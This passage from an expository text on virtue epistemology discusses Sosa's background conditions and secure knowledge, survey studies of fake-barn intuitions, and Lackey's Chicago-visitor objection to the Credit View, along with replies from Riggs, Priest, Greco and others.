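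Sosa might say that façades are not negligible in a place full of them. Kelp and colleagues reply that tomatoes aren't negligible for a player either when a fan is already throwing one. It is hard to see how Sosa could count local dangers against Henry without also counting them against C.

### Taking the lights for granted

Sosa's later work allows performers to ignore many dangers of this kind. He introduced *background conditions* in his 2017 textbook and made them central to his account in *Epistemic Explanations* (2021). A background condition must hold for the performer's skill, shape and situation to be in place, but the performer doesn't have to know that it holds, and it doesn't have to hold safely. A baseball fielder deserves full credit for a superb catch even if the floodlights could easily have failed. She can assume they will stay on unless something suggests otherwise.

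Carter and Cowan report that Sosa now grants Henry reflective knowledge as well as animal knowledge. Sosa reaches a similar verdict about Simone, a fighter pilot whose trainers often put her in a simulator without her realizing it. When she is flying, she knows full well what is happening, although she could easily have been in the simulator. She lacks only *secure* knowledge, a new grade that requires her competences to be safely in place. Henry, too, should lack only secure knowledge.

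This answers the dilemma by accepting the weaker standard and its consequence for Henry. C may assume that nobody is throwing tomatoes, so his shot can be fully apt, and Henry may assume that he isn't surrounded by façades. Kelp and colleagues also prefer the weaker standard, but they would try to keep the verdict that Henry doesn't know. They suggest that success in perception may require more than a true belief, and one of them has proposed that it requires telling barns apart from other things.

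Sosa still needs a principle for deciding what performers may ignore. Carter, in *De Minimis Normativism*, imagines the basketball player Stephen Curry practising free throws while a beaver gnaws through a utility pole outside. If the beaver had bitten the other side of the pole, the lights would have gone out. In a second version, Curry doesn't realize that he is almost too tired to shoot reliably. Sosa's theory is supposed to count the shot as fully apt in the first version but not in the second, because players have to monitor their fatigue but not the power supply. Carter accepts both verdicts but argues that the definition of a background condition doesn't imply them. A player needs normal air pressure to be in proper shape, so it counts as a background condition that he can ignore. But a drop in pressure can stiffen his joints, and players are supposed to monitor such threats to their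 shape. The definition leaves it similarly unclear whether Henry may ignore the façades.

Greco questions whether default assumptions explain anything new. Virtue epistemologists had always allowed people to know things without knowing that every background condition holds. Sosa now seems to require people to assume that the conditions hold. But the fielder's catch already seems creditable because she made it skilfully in good light, whatever she assumed about the floodlights.

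Secure knowledge raises a further problem. Sosa says that the danger to the floodlights doesn't make the catch any worse. By the same reasoning, the façades don't make Henry's belief any worse as a performance. But Sosa introduced secure knowledge to explain why we feel that people like Simone don't "really" know. If security makes a performance better, C's shot is worse than A's after all. If it doesn't, our feeling about Simone must reflect something other than the quality of the performance.

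Sosa has less to explain if most people don't share the feeling that Henry doesn't know. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (2014), recruited 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. Their story replaced the barns with houses, and participants rated whether a driver knew he had seen a real house among façades, or a cow, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). Among the 169 who passed the comprehension questions, the average ratings were 4.11 for the house and 5.05 for the cow if the driver had not yet passed any façades, and 4.51 and 5.19 if he had passed many. The house averaged 3.64 among participants over 30 and 4.89 among younger ones. Turri and colleagues, in *Knowledge and Luck* (2015), gave 135 people online a story about an ecologist who sees a squirrel. When the story had no lookalikes, 81% said he knew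 there was a squirrel in the area. This fell to 67% when lookalike prairie dogs had invaded, and to 16% when he was looking at a prairie dog. The difference between 81% and 67% was not statistically significant, but with only about 45 people per story, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Turri (2017), in *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, found that people tend to grant knowledge even when the story involves repeated encounters with fakes. Lookalikes may therefore make people somewhat less willing to say that someone knows, but most still say it. That supports Sosa against critics who treat Henry's ignorance as obvious, though it doesn't help choose between Sosa's own verdicts, which all grant Henry at least animal knowledge.

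## The Chicago visitor: does a knower deserve the credit?

Sarah and Henry both relied on their own eyes, but people learn much of what they know from others. If a stranger tells you the way and you believe her, your belief may be true mostly because of her competence. This poses a difficulty for Sosa's view that knowledge is apt belief, which is belief that is true because of the believer's own competence.

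The philosopher Jennifer Lackey turned this into an objection to several virtue epistemologists who hold the *Credit View*, the thesis that whoever knows something deserves credit for believing it truly. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) explains the view's appeal with an example from basketball. When the professional player Allen Iverson makes a three-point shot, he deserves credit for it, whereas if she made one it would be pure luck. On the Credit View, a knower deserves credit for a true belief as Iverson does for his shot, while a lucky guesser is in Lackey's position.

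She finds three versions of it. For Sosa, a true belief is to the believer's credit when its truth manifests the believer's competence. Greco requires the believer's abilities to be the most salient part of what explains the true belief. Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, says that "credit" is shorthand for attributability. On his version, being right is attributable to you only if it was neither a lucky guess nor an accident, and something is an accident to the extent that you didn't mean to do it. All three make credit necessary for knowledge, so one person who knows something without deserving credit would refute them.

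### Morris asks the way

Lackey described such a person in the 2007 paper *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*. Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult passer-by he sees, who happens to know the city extraordinarily well and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her without hesitation, and she is right.

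Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is. But the passer-by's experience of Chicago explains why Morris's belief is true rather than false, and Morris's own abilities have very little to do with it.

Lackey uses the case to pose a dilemma for the Credit View. If the standard for the credit that knowledge requires is high enough that people in Gettier cases don't deserve it, then Morris doesn't deserve it either, although he knows. If the standard is low enough for Morris to deserve credit, then people in Gettier cases deserve it too, and the Credit View can't explain what they lack, or why knowledge is better than a belief that is true by luck.

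Her first example of a Gettier case is Fiona, who is in Henry's position. Fiona's eyesight does far more to explain her true belief than Morris's choice of an adult does to explain his, so anyone who credits Morris ought to credit Fiona. This is a problem for Greco, who denies that Fiona knows. He answers that abilities are relative to environments, and that people lack the ability to recognize barns in an area full of façades. Priest (*Risk Sensitive Credit*, 2018) finds this inconsistent with what Greco writes about Timothy, who walks into a cave and correctly believes that he is facing a grizzly bear. Greco describes Timothy's ability broadly, as visual perception in good enough light. Fiona has that ability too, and can use it to recognize horses and road signs all over the county.

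Sosa escapes this version of the dilemma because he grants that people like Fiona know. Lackey regards that as an unwelcome concession. But for the dilemma to apply to him, she needs a Gettier case more like Sarah's, in which he agrees that the believer doesn't know.

### Does Morris know?

Riggs is surprised that Lackey takes Morris's knowledge for granted. He considers it "terrible epistemic practice" to pick a stranger at random and accept whatever the stranger says. He adds that Morris could sensibly walk east without believing what he has heard, since a tourist with a free day can treat it as a working hypothesis. If another visitor then asked Morris the way, Riggs would expect him to say that someone had just told him it was east, and perhaps that he didn't know whether this was right.

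Lackey replies that she never imagined Morris as so gullible. He wouldn't believe a passer-by who seemed drunk or who told him the tower was in France, and he has some idea of how people usually behave when they give directions. She thinks this is enough. If we also required him to tell honest, well-informed strangers from plausible liars, we would have to deny people a great deal of knowledge. If the woman next to you on a plane says she is Amanda, a nurse from Albuquerque with three children, you couldn't tell if she were lying. Nor could a student in a first physics class tell if the teacher were incompetent.

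These examples count against Riggs's claim that we gain very little of our knowledge as casually as Morris does. His story about the second visitor is weak evidence too, since Morris may hedge because he doesn't want to send somebody else the wrong way. In any case, the ordinary hearers Riggs describes sound much like Lackey's Morris. They would notice if a speaker hesitated or looked shifty, and they compare what they hear with what they already believe. If Morris does this much, Riggs and Lackey disagree mainly about whether he deserves credit.

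### Doing enough

Riggs separates credit from praise. A chess grandmaster who beats a nine-year-old beginner deserves little praise, but the win is certainly attributable to him. Riggs also imagines standing on a riverbank as the current carries a drowning child towards him. He waits, then lifts the child out. Although the river contributed more to the rescue than he did, he did *enough* to have saved the child. Morris can likewise do enough to deserve credit for his true belief, even if the passer-by did more.

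Priest suspects that Lackey confuses excellence with effort when she stresses how little work Morris does. A gifted sprinter may win with hardly any effort. Priest imagines another visitor, Buck, who refuses to ask anyone for directions or look at a map. Buck navigates by the sun and his memory, and reaches the tower thirteen hours later. He has worked much harder than Morris, but it is difficult to see him as a better inquirer.

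But Lackey can make her objection without mentioning effort. Greco credits Morris with being a reliable *receiver* of testimony. Lackey answers that Morris's ability to tell sober people from drunk ones doesn't substantively explain why he has a true belief about the tower's exact location. Riggs has a good reply. If he chooses a melon by its appearance, and his beliefs about melons are sound, they help explain why he ends up with a delicious one, even though somebody else grew it. Morris likewise has two chances to choose well, when he decides whom to approach and when he decides whether to believe the answer. Riggs doubts that the world contains so many convincing but unreliable informants that Morris could just as easily have believed one.

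The melon example shows how Morris's abilities can help explain his success, but it does not resolve the other half of the dilemma. Greco says several people can share credit for a success if each person's abilities are "appropriately" involved. Lackey agrees that credit can be shared, as when two birdwatchers pool their expertise to identify a golden eagle. But people in Gettier cases use their abilities too, and Greco has to explain why Morris's abilities are appropriately involved and theirs are not.

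### The quarterback and the two sheep

Sosa admits that a person who merely receives information contributes little to its being correct, but replies that partial credit is enough for knowledge. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass displays his own skill, but a teammate has to catch the ball, so he deserves only part of the credit. Sosa thinks a hearer similarly exercises a competence in receiving testimony, which is part of a wider competence that belongs to a social group. Kvanvig points out that if partial credit is enough, Henry meets the requirement too, and Sosa accepts this.

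Lackey thinks Morris resembles a much worse quarterback, one who knows not to throw to the opposing team or the spectators but has no idea whether the player who catches the ball is well placed. She also doubts that the credit belongs to a social group. Suppose Morris had asked somebody who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building. The group's competence would have been the same, but Morris's belief would have been false. She concludes that the credit should go to the individual passer-by.

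This second argument is not very strong. An archer has the same skill whether she hits or a gust makes her miss, and her hits still manifest it. Sosa could also say that the confused passer-by puts Morris in a bad situation, just as Nogot put Sarah in one. But that reply makes the quarterback comparison unnecessary, because a truthful informant would then be like the still air around an archer, which gets no share of the credit for her shot. Sosa can therefore describe the passer-by as a teammate or as part of Morris's surroundings, but only the first description gives any weight to her knowledge of the city.

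Lackey's main argument is that some people in Gettier cases also deserve partial credit. In Two Sheep, Nolan stops at a farm, sees what look like two sheep beside a rock, and believes that there are two sheep in the field. One is a sheep, but the other is a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween. Nolan's belief is still true, because a second sheep is standing behind the rock. He doesn't know that there are two sheep, but he deserves partial credit for being right because he saw one of them.

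A defender of Sosa could answer that partial credit can mean either full credit for part of a job, as when two people each write half of a book, or some credit for the whole job, as when two people carry a piano upstairs together. Nolan's credit is like a co-author's, since he is fully responsible for being right about one sheep and not at all responsible for being right about the other. The quarterback's credit is more like that of someone carrying the piano, which is the kind Sosa needs for Morris.

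Lackey doubts that the line is clear. Suppose you can see that a bird is a hawk, and an expert tells you that it is a Harris's hawk. You seem to deserve full credit for "hawk" and the expert for "Harris's", yet you still know that the bird is a Harris's hawk. However, somebody's competence accounts for each part of this belief, whereas nobody's accounts for Nolan's being right about the second sheep. Sosa could require competence to account for all of a belief's correctness but allow some of that competence to be an informant's.

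### Two jokes and two gusts

Lackey's last case, Two Jokes, blocks the appeal to co-authors. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day, her roommate Catherine secretly removes a negation sign from one of the steps. After the second day, Catherine adds a negation sign to a step. The changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella, who notices nothing, reaches a true conclusion. Her belief doesn't divide into a part she got right through skill and a part she got right through luck. Lackey holds that Isabella's competence is partly responsible for the whole success, since she wouldn't have reached the conclusion without her careful work. Even so, this is a Gettier case, and Isabella doesn't know her conclusion is true.

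Sosa can compare Catherine's jokes with the two gusts that acted on the archer's arrow. The first joke puts the proof on course to fail, and the second happens to rescue it. Isabella couldn't have succeeded without her careful work, but the archer couldn't have succeeded without a good release either, and Sosa denies that the archer's shot is apt.

This reply limits how Sosa can understand partial credit. He could say that Sarah's competence explained why she had her belief but not why it was correct. But Isabella's competence does seem to help explain why she is right, because if she had reasoned badly on the third day she would probably have reached a false conclusion. If so, Sosa can't count a belief as knowledge merely because the believer's competence *partly explains* its truth. He has to insist that the truth *manifests* competence, and then show that Morris passes this test.

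Morris depends on the passer-by just as Isabella depends on Catherine's second joke. Suppose the passer-by wants to mislead him but wrongly thinks the tower is two blocks west, so she tells him it is two blocks east. Her lie and her mistake cancel out, so Morris ends up with the same true belief as before. He has been just as careful, but he surely doesn't know where the tower is. If his belief is apt when the passer-by is honest and well informed, but not when she is a confused liar, the difference is entirely due to her.

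Sosa therefore has to say that another person's competence can help to make a belief apt in a way that luck can't. He has more recently written that his answer depends on whether belief and truth match merely by coincidence. That separates the honest passer-by from the confused liar and from Catherine, but not from Sherlock Holmes, who lamed a murderer to make Watson's conclusion true. Holmes acted competently and it was no coincidence that Watson was right, yet Watson didn't know. Sosa can exclude Holmes by counting only competence at finding things out and reporting them, since Holmes changed the facts to fit the belief. That restriction lets Sosa treat Morris and Isabella differently, but he can no longer explain whether Morris knows by looking only at what Morris contributes.

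### Is credit like a cake?

Many people feel that the passer-by deserves the credit *instead* of Morris. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The Cake Theory of Credit*, trace this to a picture of credit that they find in much of virtue epistemology, including Sosa's work. It consists of three claims:

1. Credit comes in degrees.
2. How much credit people deserve for a success depends on how far their competence, as opposed to other factors, is responsible for it.
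3. People need a high enough degree of credit for the success to be creditable to them at all.

On this picture, responsibility for a success is fixed in amount. Any that goes to an informant leaves less for the hearer, just as it would if it went to a gust of wind. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio reject the second claim. They describe Aino, who has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station in Tokyo at noon. She can't make sense of the metro maps, so she asks more than ten people for help over ninety minutes and arrives in good time. They think she deserves as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had found the way alone. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) defends a similar view of responsibility in general, on which how responsible one person is for an outcome does not depend on how responsible anyone else is.

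This is a good reason not to take credit away from Morris just because the passer-by deserves so much. But Lackey had already allowed that people can share credit, and the rest of her dilemma doesn't assume that one person's credit reduces another's. Isabella's luck would still prevent her from knowing even if Catherine's jokes took nothing away from her credit.

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio think that Sosa's account handles Morris better than Greco's does, because Morris's competence can manifest in his true belief without being the most salient part of the explanation. However, Sosa also holds that credit comes in degrees, but a success either manifests a competence or it doesn't. He once suggested that a shot is more apt if it manifests a more reliable competence. They reply with an example of two archers who both hit their targets at midday, one of whom would also shoot well in the dark.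 That archer is more reliable overall, but doesn't deserve extra credit for the midday shot.

### Knowing together

Greco recalls in *The Transmission of Knowledge* that Lackey's objection first got him thinking about testimony. In his later answer, he gives up the claim that knowledge is always to the individual knower's credit. According to Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio, he now recognizes two ways of coming to know, through one's own competent agency and through competent participation in *joint* agency. People act jointly, in his sense, if they intend to do something together, share some of their plans, affect each other's actions, and achieve something they couldn't achieve in the same way alone. When the passer-by shares her knowledge with Morris, his true belief is attributable to their joint action, not to his part in it.

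This fits a conversation between two willing people, but it is less clear what to say about an eavesdropper. She learns where the tower is from the same words, although the passer-by does not intend to act together with her. Greco denies that all testimonial knowledge is transmitted, so he could say that the eavesdropper gains knowledge without transmission. He would then need one explanation of why Morris knows and another of why the eavesdropper does, even though both have true beliefs because of the passer-by's knowledge of Chicago.

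Sosa's social competence is looser, since people can learn from manuscripts whose authors died long ago. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio object that sharing credit so freely gives it to the wrong people. If Aino had been on her way to blow up the station, the helpful strangers would seem to share credit for the bombing. Sosa could reply that the strangers' competence was only in giving directions, and the bombing doesn't manifest that competence. Credit would then belong to everyone whose competence the success jointly manifests.

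Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio test this idea with a hiker called Olos, who finds a man with methanol poisoning. Olos knows that ethanol is the treatment and gives him the little he has. Ounas, who knows nothing of Olos, comes along later and does the same. Neither dose would have been enough alone, but together they cure him. Now suppose that Olos was incompetent and thought he was giving the man water. The cure no longer manifests the competence of both, so by this idea Ounas should deserve less credit. They find that absurd, since Ounas did exactly the same thing in both versions.

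### Does aptness need credit?

If Ounas deserves the same credit whether or not Olos was competent, then Morris seems to deserve as much credit for believing a confused liar as for believing an honest expert, since he was equally careful both times. But he knows where the tower is only if he spoke to the expert. This kind of credit can therefore be the same with or without knowledge, so Sosa has good reason not to explain one through the other.

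Sosa defines aptness in terms of success, competence and manifestation, not credit, so a knower doesn't have to deserve credit for a belief to be apt. Hearts and thermostats can perform aptly, and nobody thinks they deserve credit for it. The same point helps with other supposed counterexamples to the Credit View. Vaesen (2011), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, lists innate, testimonial and perceptual knowledge, and adds a new kind of case from extended cognition, the idea that thinking can take place partly in tools outside the head. If people had innate knowledge, they would have done nothing to earn it. Riggs answers that it would still come from their own cognitive mechanisms and so would be attributable to them. Credit in that sense is little more than what Sosa already calls aptness.

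Credit plays a larger role in Sosa's higher grades of knowledge. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, explains that the higher grades are better because they are more creditable to the knower, and that only secure knowledge is fully creditable. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio reply with the case of Malla, who makes a poison by counting drops of ten ingredients and kills someone with it. The lights could easily have dimmed without her noticing, and then she would have miscounted and made the poison too weak. Her success was not secure, but the killing is no less her own doing. If they are right, Sosa needs another reason for ranking secure knowledge highest, though he can keep his account of animal knowledge.
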